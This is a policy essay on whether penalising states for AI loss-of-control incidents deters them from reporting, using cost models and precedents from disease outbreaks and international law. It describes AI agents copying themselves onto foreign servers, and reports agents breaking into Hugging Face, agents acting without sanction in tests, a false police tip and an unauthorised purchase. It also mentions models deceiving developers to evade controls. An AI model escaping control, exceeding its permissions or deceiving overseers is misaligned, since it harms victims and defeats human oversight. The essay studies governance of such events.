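# Whether punishing states for AI control failures discourages them from disclosing incidents

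## What it means for a state to lose control of an AI system and report it

When an AI system escapes the control of the people in charge of it, the government with authority over that system has to decide whether to tell other countries. An early report lets them look for the system on their own networks and shut it down before it does much damage. But other states may respond by imposing sanctions on the reporting government, cutting trade with it or blaming it publicly. People disagree about how much that prospect keeps governments silent, and whether a milder response would lead them to report sooner. Governments have faced much the same choice over disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents.

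In a hypothetical case, a laboratory in a mid-sized country tests software with several thousand AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks on their own. Its engineers find that some of the agents have copied themselves onto computers in two neighbouring countries, renting some servers and breaking into others. The laboratory shuts down every copy it can reach, but it cannot reach the ones abroad and does not know how many there are. So far the copies have hurt nobody.

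That evening the laboratory informs the ministry. If the ministry calls the neighbours at once, their technicians can search for the copies while there are still only a few. But the ministry's lawyers expect the call to lead to demands for payment, and its trade officials fear that the foreign firm that supplies the country's AI chips will be pressured to stop. If the ministry waits, the laboratory may be able to remove the copies without anyone abroad finding out, or the copies may spread and the neighbours may trace them back to their source.

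### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The wording follows the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for a brief by 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. They issued the brief in September 2026, after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

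The definition depends on whether people still control the system, whatever caused them to lose control. A criminal who has an agent write ransomware is misusing the agent but still controls it. By contrast, the panel's summary page for the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, describes a series of actions whose individual steps no human directed. In an ordinary malfunction, the system does its job badly, but its operators can correct it or switch it off.

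Misuse or a malfunction can turn into loss of control. A hacker may release self-copying agents and then find that they no longer respond. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) list "pure malfunctions" among the possible triggers, meaning faults that do not stem from a system pursuing the wrong goals. They expect such faults to occur now and then even if developers learn to give AI systems the right goals.

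Other definitions are stricter. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the one in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which a system must be operating outside anyone's control and regaining control must be "extremely costly or impossible". This definition suits the paper's purpose of planning for catastrophes, but it suits disclosure badly, because a warning is much less useful once regaining control has become extremely costly. If the neighbours in the invented case could switch off the copies in an afternoon, the case would not count as a loss of control under this definition.

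Stix and colleagues found no agreed definition of loss of control in the literature. A US Senate bill they cite would cover a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended. They propose three degrees instead: "deviation" for events that are fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control for great damage that people can still contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control for permanent outcomes such as human extinction. They worry that loose definitions invite false alarms. A government that fears punishment can also exploit the lack of an agreed definition by choosing the strictest one and maintaining that it had nothing to report.

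Some critics object to the label "loss of control" itself. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the UN panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and pushed ordinary corporate liability aside. An incident can fit both descriptions, because a company's carelessness can let agents act without anyone's direction. The panel, too, counts neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson of the incident. Calling an event a loss of control therefore doesn't determine who was at fault. A government may still care which name an incident gets, since a state that let a careless company operate will find it harder to ask for leniency than one that had an unforeseeable accident.

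### Operator, home state and victim

A state can be the operator of the system, the home state of the company that runs it, or the victim.

A state is the operator when one of its own bodies runs the AI system. It then learns the facts of an incident first and cannot shift the blame to a company. Small-scale incidents of this kind have already happened. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people across ten test runs. The institute published its account in July 2026. Armed forces and intelligence agencies can also be operators, but reporting rules cover them less fully. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026)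 tested ten incidents against draft criteria for deciding when a national incident calls for an international response. The incident involving military targeting was excluded at an early step because the criteria defer to exemptions in existing rules.

A home state depends on a company for its facts, at least at first. It has legal power over the company, so other states will look to it for answers. Few countries can be in this position with the most capable systems because, as Schwab and colleagues point out, developers in the United States and China build most of them. Other governments have to deal with models made by foreign companies that they can neither license nor tax.

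Those governments are more likely to experience a serious incident as victims, with foreign AI agents running on their computers or damaging their systems. A victim has little reason to fear punishment, although it may not want to reveal weak defences. Its warning can expose a home state that has not reported the incident.

A state can have more than one of these roles. In the invented case, the ministry represents the home state and the neighbours are victims, but the home state would also be a victim if the agents had broken into a bank in its capital as well. The operator and the home state can also be different countries, as when a government's tax office runs a foreign model. Fear of punishment mostly affects operators and home states, and a government may not know for some days which roles it has.

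### Why a company's report is not yet disclosure

Disclosure means that a government tells other governments or an international body about an incident before serious harm occurs or soon after. A company's report to its own regulator is useful, but it is not disclosure in this sense because it does not inform anyone outside the country.

Several people must act before a state discloses an incident to other governments. Someone at the company must notice the problem and decide to report it. The regulator must understand the report and pass it to the ministries that deal with foreign governments. Ministers must then decide to tell those governments. Fear of fines at home affects the company's decision, while fear of sanctions from abroad mainly affects the ministers'. A country's companies could therefore report incidents reliably while its government discloses none of them abroad.

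A company may also publish its own account of an incident, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in 2026, and foreign governments can read it. This may serve the same purpose as a disclosure by the company's government, but it is little evidence of whether that government would have disclosed the incident itself.

The distinction matters partly because countries can't rely on their own reports alone. According to the UN panel, no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Gomez and colleagues write that even in a single incident, a developer may see its system do something dangerous but not see the harm, because it happens on someone else's machines. In the invented case, the laboratory knows what the agents are and how they work, but the neighbours have the computers.

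### What other states may do in response

A failure penalty is any punishment that others impose on a state because the incident happened, whether or not the state reported it. A concealment penalty is any additional punishment for hiding the incident or reporting it late. Suppose the neighbours suspend a trade agreement for three months because the agents got out, then extend the suspension to a year when they learn that the ministry withheld the news for six weeks. The first three months are a failure penalty, and the other nine are a concealment penalty.

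A protective measure is a step other states take to shield themselves. It may hurt the reporting state even if no one intends it as punishment. Many of the consequences a government may fear after admitting a loss of control can serve either to protect other states or to punish the one that reported.

| Step by other states | As a failure penalty | As a protective measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Asset freezes or trade limits on the laboratory, its backers or the whole country | Rarely protective, since a freeze does not stop an agent that is already running |
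| Chip or cloud cut-off | An export ban that sets back the country's AI industry for years | Suspension of the rented computers on which the agents run |
| Compensation claims | Payment for damage and clean-up abroad | None |
| Network blocks | A block that stays up after the agents are gone | Filtering of traffic from the country while the agents are spreading |
| Sabotage | An attack on a data centre to weaken a rival | An attack on the machines that host the agents, if the local government cannot or will not act |
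| Public blame | Condemnation in speeches and votes | A public warning that names the source, so that others can check their systems |

The difference between a protective measure and a punishment is often motive, but the reporting state can see only the harm. If a neighbour cuts the data links and a bank's foreign payments stop, the bank loses the same money whether the neighbour was frightened or angry. Because the cut comes straight after the report and is caused by it, ministers will reasonably count it as a consequence of reporting. If the neighbour is a rival, they may suspect that safety is a pretext.

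The protective measures can be severe. For serious incidents, Gruetzemacher lists splitting up or shutting down networks and denying the system computing power. For the worst accidental incidents, the list includes shutdowns across several countries and decoupling cross-border infrastructure. Gruetzemacher leaves the geopolitics aside, but says that dealing with a system entrenched worldwide will require either coordination or violating other nations' sovereignty.

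Such measures may also last a long time. Gruetzemacher argues that governments should not relax containment until they have eliminated the threat, because a hostile system may leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again once the barriers come down. This is sound advice for neighbouring states, but it leaves the reporting state under a blockade with no set end date. To get the blockade lifted, the state would have to show that no copies remain, which is very hard to prove. It would face this problem even if other states firmly promised not to punish it.

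### Duties to report as of late 2026

Existing reporting duties fall mainly on companies, which report to domestic authorities. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act gives them two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. The code also includes the principle that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's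 RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, sets a limit of 72 hours. China also requires incident reports, and its emergency guidelines for generative AI sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Elsewhere there is less law. Across the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, including the EU, only 22 percent of the provisions relevant to general-purpose AI are binding.

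Much of this law would not cover the hypothetical case, in which the agents have escaped but hurt nobody. Gomez and colleagues read the EU act as requiring actual harm in all four of its categories of serious incident, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. California counts loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury, and New York has adopted the same definition. A separate Californian clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour. Whether the laboratory had to report the escape could therefore depend on whether its agents had concealed what they did.

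Gomez and colleagues propose that a developer's loss of control should immediately trigger international escalation, regardless of how much harm has occurred so far. They model this on the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's binding rules on outbreaks, which require states to report even a single case of smallpox.

No treaty appears to require states specifically to tell one another about AI incidents. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI has a general clause on exchanging information, but it sets no deadline and does not tie the exchange to incidents. In September 2026 a proposed channel for the United States and China to warn each other of incidents was still under discussion, as TechSpot reported in *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). On 9 November, nine governments, including those of France, Japan and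 the United Kingdom but not the United States or China, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026, published on Government.nl). The signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information on serious "AI control incidents", including between governments, and of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. They also want legal frameworks that make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. The declaration leaves open how those frameworks would treat a government that reports early.

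## The view that punishment drives incidents into hiding

Many health officials and writers on AI governance think that punishing a government for an accident it has reported makes other governments less likely to report theirs. They want other countries to respond to a report with help, or at least without reprisals.

People in public health have long complained that punishment discourages reporting. When Peru reported a cholera outbreak in 1991, its South American neighbours immediately banned its food. Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in illness and lost work, according to Malani and Laxminarayan's *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (2007). Its health minister said "nothing compares to the loss of markets". After the Omicron travel bans of 2021, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO),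 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the current system "disincentivises countries from alerting others to threats", according to the South China Morning Post's *Omicron puts travel bans and vaccines inequity front and centre*.

In AI governance, the argument has mostly concerned companies. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises the non-profit's closed-door session with 36 experts in December 2025. It states that "punitive regulatory environments discourage disclosure altogether", but adds that purely voluntary systems also miss serious harms. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that an honest report is risky because it may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to establish. Fear of lawsuits may even stop companies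 from writing the facts down. A commentary from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms, argues that the firms best able to understand AI failures are also the most reluctant to document them.

The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a promise of reduced or no penalty for those who report in time and cooperate. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief, recommends pilot schemes to encourage candid, early reports. Schwab and colleagues note that India has designed its national AI incident database so that reporting carries no threat of penalty. Supporters can also cite EU aviation rules, which require people to report safety problems but treat honest reporters leniently and remove identifying details. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents with AI agents, suggests a similar approach for the EU's AI Act.

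Fewer writers have applied the argument to governments. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short undated memo, predicts that because the two countries mistrust each other, reporting between them will be most feasible if it is "voluntary, confidential, and non-punitive". Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, also propose a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments, and would exclude disputes over who was responsible. But extending the argument from companies to governments is a large step, because a regulator that offers a company leniency usually controls the penalty, whereas a government that reports an incident may face many other governments, each free to respond as it likes.

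### When a government gains by reporting

A government that knows about an incident can compare the likely cost of reporting it with the likely cost of silence. Four quantities matter:

- **F** is the failure penalty for the incident itself.
- **C** is the concealment penalty for hiding it.
- **d**, the discovery probability, is the chance that other states will find out without being told, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain).
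- **B** is the harm the state spares itself by getting help early.

If the government reports, it pays F but saves B, so reporting costs it F − B. If it stays silent, it pays nothing unless others find out, in which case it pays both penalties. The expected cost of silence is therefore d(F + C). The government does better by reporting when

F − B < d(F + C),

which rearranges to

**(1 − d)F < B + dC.**

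The left side is the failure penalty the government can expect to escape by staying silent, which would be zero if discovery were certain. The right side is the help the government gives up by staying silent, plus the concealment penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it.

Ministers will probably count protective measures as part of F. F may also include reputational damage, which no foreign government can waive. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, expresses doubt that any voluntary scheme will get developers to share near-misses that could hurt their reputation. Governments may be just as sensitive about their own reputations.

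The penalty for concealing an incident is often vague, even in domestic law. Schwab and colleagues examined 27 provisions on reporting serious AI incidents and found that 19 named no consequence for failing to report. The government can also only guess how likely a concealed incident is to be discovered, because that depends on victims, journalists, foreign intelligence services and independent researchers.

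B covers only what the reporting state saves for itself. In the hypothetical case of the escaped agents, an early call might spare the two neighbours enormous damage, but that saving doesn't affect the ministry's decision unless the ministry cares about the neighbours for their own sake or expects something in return. A state can therefore withhold a warning that would save the world far more than it would cost the state to give. Because the neighbours would save so much, they can afford to pay for warnings. If a call would save them 100 units, they could spend 10 on helping the caller and still be 90 units better off.

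### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative and in arbitrary units. In the starting row, F is 40, C is 10, d is 0.5 and B is 10. By staying silent, the government avoids an expected 20 units of failure penalty but loses 15, so it does not disclose. Each of the other rows changes only one number.

| Case | (1 − d)F | B + dC | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 15 | Stays silent |
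| Smaller failure penalty (F = 25) | 12.5 | 15 | Reports |
| Larger concealment penalty (C = 25) | 20 | 22.5 | Reports |
| More valuable help (B = 16) | 20 | 21 | Reports |
| Likelier discovery (d = 0.7) | 12 | 17 | Reports |

When discovery is as likely as not, other states have four ways to get the government to report, and leniency is only one of them. They have fewer options if they are unlikely to find out. If d falls to 0.1 and the other numbers return to their starting values, the government avoids an expected 36 units by staying silent and loses only 11. To make it report by threats alone, other states would have to raise C above 260, which is 26 times its starting level and more than six times the penalty for the accident itself. The threat has to be that large because they could carry it out only one time in ten.

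Cutting F below about 12 would also work. This too is a big change, and it may be impossible if protective measures and lost reputation already add up to more than that. But help can make up the difference, because even if F can't go below 20, the government will still report as long as B is above 17.

The case for leniency and help is therefore much stronger when an accident is easy to hide than when it is likely to become known anyway. The inequality doesn't establish how easy AI incidents are to hide or how closely real governments follow this reasoning. It also leaves out the possibility that a smaller penalty for failure will make governments less careful about preventing accidents.

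### Malani and Laxminarayan's model of outbreak reporting

Economists have studied the same choice for disease outbreaks. *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) treats it as a signalling game, in which a government has private, imperfect evidence of an outbreak and the other players have to draw conclusions from what it reveals.

In their 2007 draft, Malani and Laxminarayan model three players: a country, its trading partners and the WHO. The country first decides how much to spend on looking for outbreaks. If it finds one, it chooses whether to report it. After a report, the WHO sends medical help and the trading partners restrict trade. Malani and Laxminarayan call these restrictions sanctions, although their purpose is to keep the disease out. The outbreak may then grow into an epidemic, which is less likely if help has arrived.

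In the basic version, the country reports if

S ≤ [p₁(0) − p₁(c)]y.

S is the harm sanctions do to the country, p₁(0) is the chance of an epidemic without help, and p₁(c) is the chance with an amount of help c. The harm from deaths an epidemic would cause at home is y, measured on the same scale as S. The country, unlike the WHO, doesn't count deaths abroad. Suppose an epidemic would do the country 100 units of harm and help would cut the chance of one from 30 to 10 percent. Help is then worth 20 units, and the country reports if sanctions would do it no more harm than that. This is essentially the earlier inequality with a discovery probability of zero, because in the basic version nobody sanctions a country that keeps quiet.

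Countries sometimes restrict trade with partners that have reported nothing, because they fear those partners have missed or hidden an outbreak. In 2005, for example, Vietnam banned poultry imports from 16 countries over bird flu. Such restrictions make reporting more attractive, since a country already losing trade has less left to lose. If the country in the example loses 8 units while it stays silent, it will accept sanctions of up to 28 for reporting. Malani and Laxminarayan conclude that sanctions triggered by a report discourage disclosure, while sanctions based on fear of an undetected outbreak encourage it.

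For AI, the equivalent might be standing limits on network traffic from countries with weak oversight of their laboratories. A government couldn't avoid these limits by hiding an accident, but the limits would also hurt countries that had never had one. The 2007 draft suggests a partial solution. If the WHO could audit countries and credibly reveal how risky each one was, the safer countries would volunteer for audits to get lighter restrictions. Trading partners would then become more suspicious of the rest, and the safest of those would volunteer too. Under certain conditions, this would continue until only the riskiest country had not asked for an audit.

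Better detection technology can discourage countries from reporting. A positive result from a more accurate test is more convincing, so trading partners restrict trade more sharply after a report. They also have less reason to suspect countries that report nothing. Informal surveillance, such as monitoring rumours, is less likely to discourage disclosure because it doesn't depend on what the government chooses to reveal.

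Laxminarayan and Malani (2009), in *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks*, recommend more valuable medical help, and perhaps payments to offset the cost of sanctions, but say that limiting trading partners' sanctions would not be useful. One reason may be that sanctions also save lives. In the 2007 draft, expected deaths after a positive test rise if trading partners ease sanctions when countries are already reporting. The same reasoning would favour keeping a network block that stops agents from spreading, while compensating the state it hurts.

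The draft also suggests that trading partners' promises of restraint may be worth little. In a game played only once, partners will do whatever protects them best when the report arrives, regardless of what they said beforehand. A country that expects to gain little from reporting also has less reason to look for outbreaks, so harsh treatment of those who report can leave governments unaware of outbreaks as well as unwilling to disclose them.

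The model supports only part of the case against punishment. It has no penalty for concealment, because Malani and Laxminarayan assume that nobody will sanction a country that has just suffered a full epidemic, partly because doing so would be politically unpalatable. The model therefore can't show whether punishing concealment would work. Its predictions also hold only if governments behave as the model describes, although Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, found that African countries' meningitis reports changed with the incentives.

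### Officials who hide news from their superiors

Both the inequality and the model treat a government as a single person who knows what has happened. But anyone who has to pass the news on may have reasons to hold it back. If news of an incident must pass through an engineer, a regulator, a senior official and a minister, and each passes it on four times out of five, other countries will hear about only 41 percent of incidents.

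An official's incentives can also differ from the country's. Suppose foreign governments have lowered F to 25, so that the country would gain by reporting. The head of the agency that ran the AI system still expects to be dismissed if the minister hears about the accident. The agency head faces a failure penalty of 40, a concealment penalty of 10 and an even chance of discovery, and values foreign help at only 2 because it goes to the country. Silence reduces the agency head's expected failure penalty by 20, while the expected concealment penalty and lost help add up to only 7. The agency head therefore stays silent, and the minister can't accept the foreign governments' offer without knowing about the accident.

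Research on incident reporting has found this kind of fear in other settings. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of India, lists fear of regulators and, separately, fear of how supervisors and co-workers will react. Saak and Hennessy (2016), in *A model of reporting and controlling outbreaks by public health agencies*, study local health agencies that can ask state or federal agencies for help with a suspected outbreak. Because the higher agencies can't grant every request, the local ones may have an incentive to ask strategically. The requests may therefore depend on how much help the higher agencies can offer as well as on how much disease there is. Neither study measures how often officials hide AI accidents from national leaders.

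If such hiding is common, leniency between states won't be enough, and leaders would also have to protect the people who bring them bad news. The Future Society recommends that companies give staff protected ways to raise concerns outside the management hierarchy, and ministries could do the same. Leniency from other states might help indirectly, because a minister who doesn't expect sanctions has less reason to be angry with the official who reports the accident.

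A penalty for concealment may punish leaders who did not know that their subordinates had concealed an incident. But leaders who expect to be punished for this have a reason to find out what their subordinates have not reported.

### Waiting before reporting

Governments can also delay reporting an incident without hiding it permanently. According to Malani and Laxminarayan, health authorities in Guangdong told the national government about the first cluster of SARS cases in November 2002. China informed the WHO in early February 2003 and did not let WHO teams into the province until early April.

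A government that would rather report than stay silent for good may still do best by waiting. In the worked example with F at 25, the ministry loses 15 units by reporting at once and 17.5 by staying silent permanently. Suppose the laboratory has a 40 percent chance of quietly removing every copy of the agents within a week, and the neighbours won't notice anything before then. If the clean-up fails, the ministry will report, but help will be worth only 4 by then. Waiting a week has an expected loss of 0.6 × (25 − 4), or 12.6, so the ministry waits, and the neighbours are warned a week late if the clean-up fails.

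A penalty for lateness could change this. If the neighbours added the full concealment penalty of 10 for a late report, the ministry's loss from waiting would be 18.6 and it would call at once. But the neighbours would need to prove when the ministry first knew, and *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act against their operators' wishes, points out that the organisation running an agent also controls the records and the timing. Laxminarayan and Malani suggest making sanctions proportional to the size of the outbreak when the country reports it, so that the penalty doesn't depend on what anyone knew. For AI, the penalty could depend on how far the agents had spread by the time of the report.

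A report can be late because the incident was detected late, not because anyone hid it. In July 2026 a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that the company detected it in late September and notified the police in early October, so most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip.

### Reporting before the facts are clear

Early evidence is often wrong or incomplete. *Deviant Machines* notes that Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents. A ministry that has just heard from its laboratory may not know whether agents have escaped or an engineer has misread a log.

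If it reports a false alarm, it may suffer the consequences without needing any help. Malani and Laxminarayan point out that sanctions can arrive before anyone has run a second test. Suppose the neighbours impose the full failure penalty as soon as they hear from the ministry, whether or not the alarm turns out to be real. The ministry then gains by reporting only if the probability that the alarm is real is greater than

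F / [B + d(F + C)].

If F is 25 and the other numbers stay at their starting values, the ministry has to be about 91 percent sure that the alarm is real before it calls. If F is 10, it will call as soon as it thinks the alarm is more likely to be real than false. A failure penalty can delay a report even when it isn't large enough to prevent one, because the ministry will keep investigating until it is nearly certain. The neighbours could shorten the delay without giving up their defences by promising that, if the alarm proves false, they will quickly lift any restrictions and pay for the disruption.

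## The case for penalties, and the proposal to punish only concealment

Punishment may be worth keeping even if it leads governments to hide some incidents, because a government that expects to be punished for accidents has more reason to prevent them. If reporting an accident were enough to avoid punishment, a government could let its laboratories take risks that fall mostly on other countries. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when others bear the consequences of failure. One compromise would keep penalties but make them heavier for governments that hide an accident than for those that report it.

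### Penalties and care

Suppose the ministry in the hypothetical case could require stronger containment at its laboratory, which would cost 2 units a year and cut the yearly chance of an escape from 20 to 10 percent. An escape causes 15 units of harm to the home state, or 5 if the state gets foreign help, and 100 units to its neighbours if nobody warns them.

With the penalties from the starting case (F = 40, C = 10 and d = 0.5), the government would hide an escape and expect to lose 40 units, 25 in penalties and 15 in harm. Containment cuts the chance of this loss by ten percentage points, which saves 4 units a year, so the government pays for it. If the neighbours promised a full amnesty to any government that reports, the government would report every escape and lose only 5 units each time. Containment would then save half a unit a year and would no longer be worth buying.

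The amnesty therefore doubles the number of escapes, but the neighbours may still be better off. If a warning cuts their loss per escape from 100 units to 20, they lose an average of 4 units a year under the amnesty and 10 under the penalties. If a warning cuts the loss only to 60, they lose 12 under the amnesty and should prefer the penalties. An amnesty that doubles the number of escapes is worth having only if a warning more than halves the damage from each one.

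Some evidence suggests that unwelcome consequences make companies more careful. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study of US laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 percent on average, possibly because the laws deterred unsafe practices. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. These companies answered to a regulator they could not ignore, so the figures are weak evidence of how a government would react to pressure from abroad.

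Penalties can only deter avoidable carelessness. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report on harm from AI agents, Haykel (2025) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, even though OpenAI had built safeguards against that kind of purchase. Haykel concludes that agents may do harm even without gross negligence by their developers. Where no affordable precaution would have prevented an accident, a penalty does little for safety except by discouraging the activity altogether, and it gives the government a reason to hide the accident.

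Other states could penalise only careless governments. They would need to judge how careful a government had been, using evidence that the government mostly controls. A government that met the required standard would face no penalty for the accidents that still happened, so it would have little reason to run fewer dangerous tests.

### Compensation for victims

Penalties can also pay for the damage. If the neighbours in the hypothetical case cannot claim compensation, their taxpayers and businesses bear the cost of an experiment from which they stood to gain nothing.

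Private lawsuits are unlikely to fill this gap. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that national liability law can't adequately handle cross-border AI harm. For example, if a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American model, the American developer's legal responsibility for bad advice is unclear. Courts' capacity and the compensation they award also vary greatly between countries.

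Governments can compensate victims without punishing anyone. Tran looks at pooled funds and insurance schemes for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries, some of which pay without first settling who was at fault. A similar fund for AI accidents would let governments compensate victims quickly while keeping the penalty for a reporting state low. But if every member paid the same contribution, a careless government would pass most of the cost of its accidents to the others. Charging more to countries with worse accident records would restore some of the incentive to take care, but also some of the incentive to hide accidents.

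### What a victim state could claim

The *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), reproduced by the Centre for International Law, are the usual statement of the law. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, adopted them. Under them, a state is responsible for an act or omission that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

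Attribution is easiest when the state is the operator. The conduct of a state body counts as the state's own, even if the body exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, so a government could not escape responsibility by showing that its AI institute had broken internal rules. The articles do not mention AI agents, so a victim would have a stronger case against the institute's decision to run the test than against what the agents did afterwards.

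A home state is not automatically responsible for a private company's conduct, but it becomes responsible if it directed or controlled that conduct, or if it later "acknowledges and adopts" it as its own. A minister can therefore tell neighbouring states where the agents came from without accepting the laboratory's actions as the state's, but defending those actions is legally risky.

The neighbours would more likely complain that the home state had failed to supervise the laboratory. The Commission set out the relevant duties in a second text, the *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Centre for International Law, 2001). A state must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm across its borders or at least minimise the risk. It must authorise hazardous activities in advance, assess the danger to other countries and share the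 assessment with them. In an emergency, it must notify the states likely to be affected without delay. It may withhold industrial secrets and information vital to national security, but must still share as much as it can in good faith.

These duties would cover even a small chance of disaster, which suits loss of control, but they apply only to activities that threaten harm "through their physical consequences". Agents that shut down a power station might meet that test, but agents that copy themselves onto rented servers and steal data might not.

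The prevention articles are also not a treaty. Pemmaraju recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the General Assembly took note of them, and the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) listed no treaty based on them. A victim would have to rely on customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding.

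Two old cases would support the argument for penalties. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter that had damaged land in the United States. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them.

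Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go further in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that the right to life and the precautionary principle already oblige states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. The precautionary principle holds that uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against grave harm. If they are right, a government that left its most dangerous laboratories unregulated would be in breach before any AI escaped control. But they acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal content, and a ministry deciding whether to tell neighbouring states about an incident could not be sure that a court would accept their argument.

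If the neighbours established a breach, they could demand full reparation. Reparation for the agents' escape might include the cost of searching and repairing computers, lost profits that businesses could prove, an apology, and guarantees against another escape. A tribunal would take into account any negligence by the neighbours that contributed to the damage, such as poorly protected servers.

A government that concealed the escape could owe more. If a warning would have cut the neighbours' loss from 100 units to 20, they could argue that the failure to warn them caused the other 80. This liability would partly penalise concealment. But the amount would depend on the damage, with nothing added to make up for concealed incidents that never come to light. A government with an even chance of being caught would expect to pay only half that amount.

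The responsibility articles also limit how an injured state can enforce a claim. It may take countermeasures, which means temporarily suspending some of its own obligations to the responsible state, such as a trade concession. It may do this only to make the responsible state meet its obligations, such as paying compensation. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury, may not involve force, and must end once the responsible state has complied. A network block that broke an agreement on data links might instead be lawful on grounds of necessity, if it was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The blocking state might still owe compensation for losses the block caused.

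An injured state may also waive its claim, which gives a safe harbour a legal basis. But when an accident injures several states, each can make its own claim, and a waiver by one does not bind the others. Governments don't always bring the claims they are entitled to, and none brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union after Chernobyl.

### Sabotage of dangerous projects

Some strategists expect states to respond to a rival's AI project with much more than legal claims. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state will act against a rival that tries to build AI far more capable than anyone else's, because the rival may dominate it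 if the project succeeds, and the system may endanger everyone if the rival loses control.

They therefore expect threatened states to sabotage such projects. A state might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then physically attack data centres if those failed. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter governments from starting a reckless race. They suggest that states prevent escalation by making clear in advance what would provoke each response and by building data centres away from cities.

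This threat gives a government that has just lost control of a system a strong reason to keep quiet. Rivals would learn from a report that the country has a powerful AI project and cannot contain it, and the report might also help them find the data centre. Suppose the risk of sabotage doubles the failure penalty to 80, and there is an even chance of discovery. By the inequality in the previous section, the government avoids an expected 40 units by staying silent and gives up only 15.

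The result changes if rivals are already watching closely. If discovery is 90 percent likely, a government that stays silent avoids a loss of only 8 units but incurs one of 19, so it does better by reporting despite the larger penalty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's scheme depends on rivals being able to observe each other's projects. The United States and China might watch each other well enough for that. A government whose project had attracted little attention would be more tempted to hide an accident, because reporting it could make the project a target.

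Concealing an incident also carries military risks. If escaped agents break into a rival's government network, the rival may mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack and retaliate. By calling early, the home state can explain what happened and invite foreign technicians to disable servers on its territory, which would be far more dangerous without its consent. The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, so a strike on a data centre simply over an accident would be hard to justify. The law on covert cyberattacks that fall short of force is less settled, and a ministry could not count on the law to protect it from either kind of attack.

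### Charging reporters what silence would have cost

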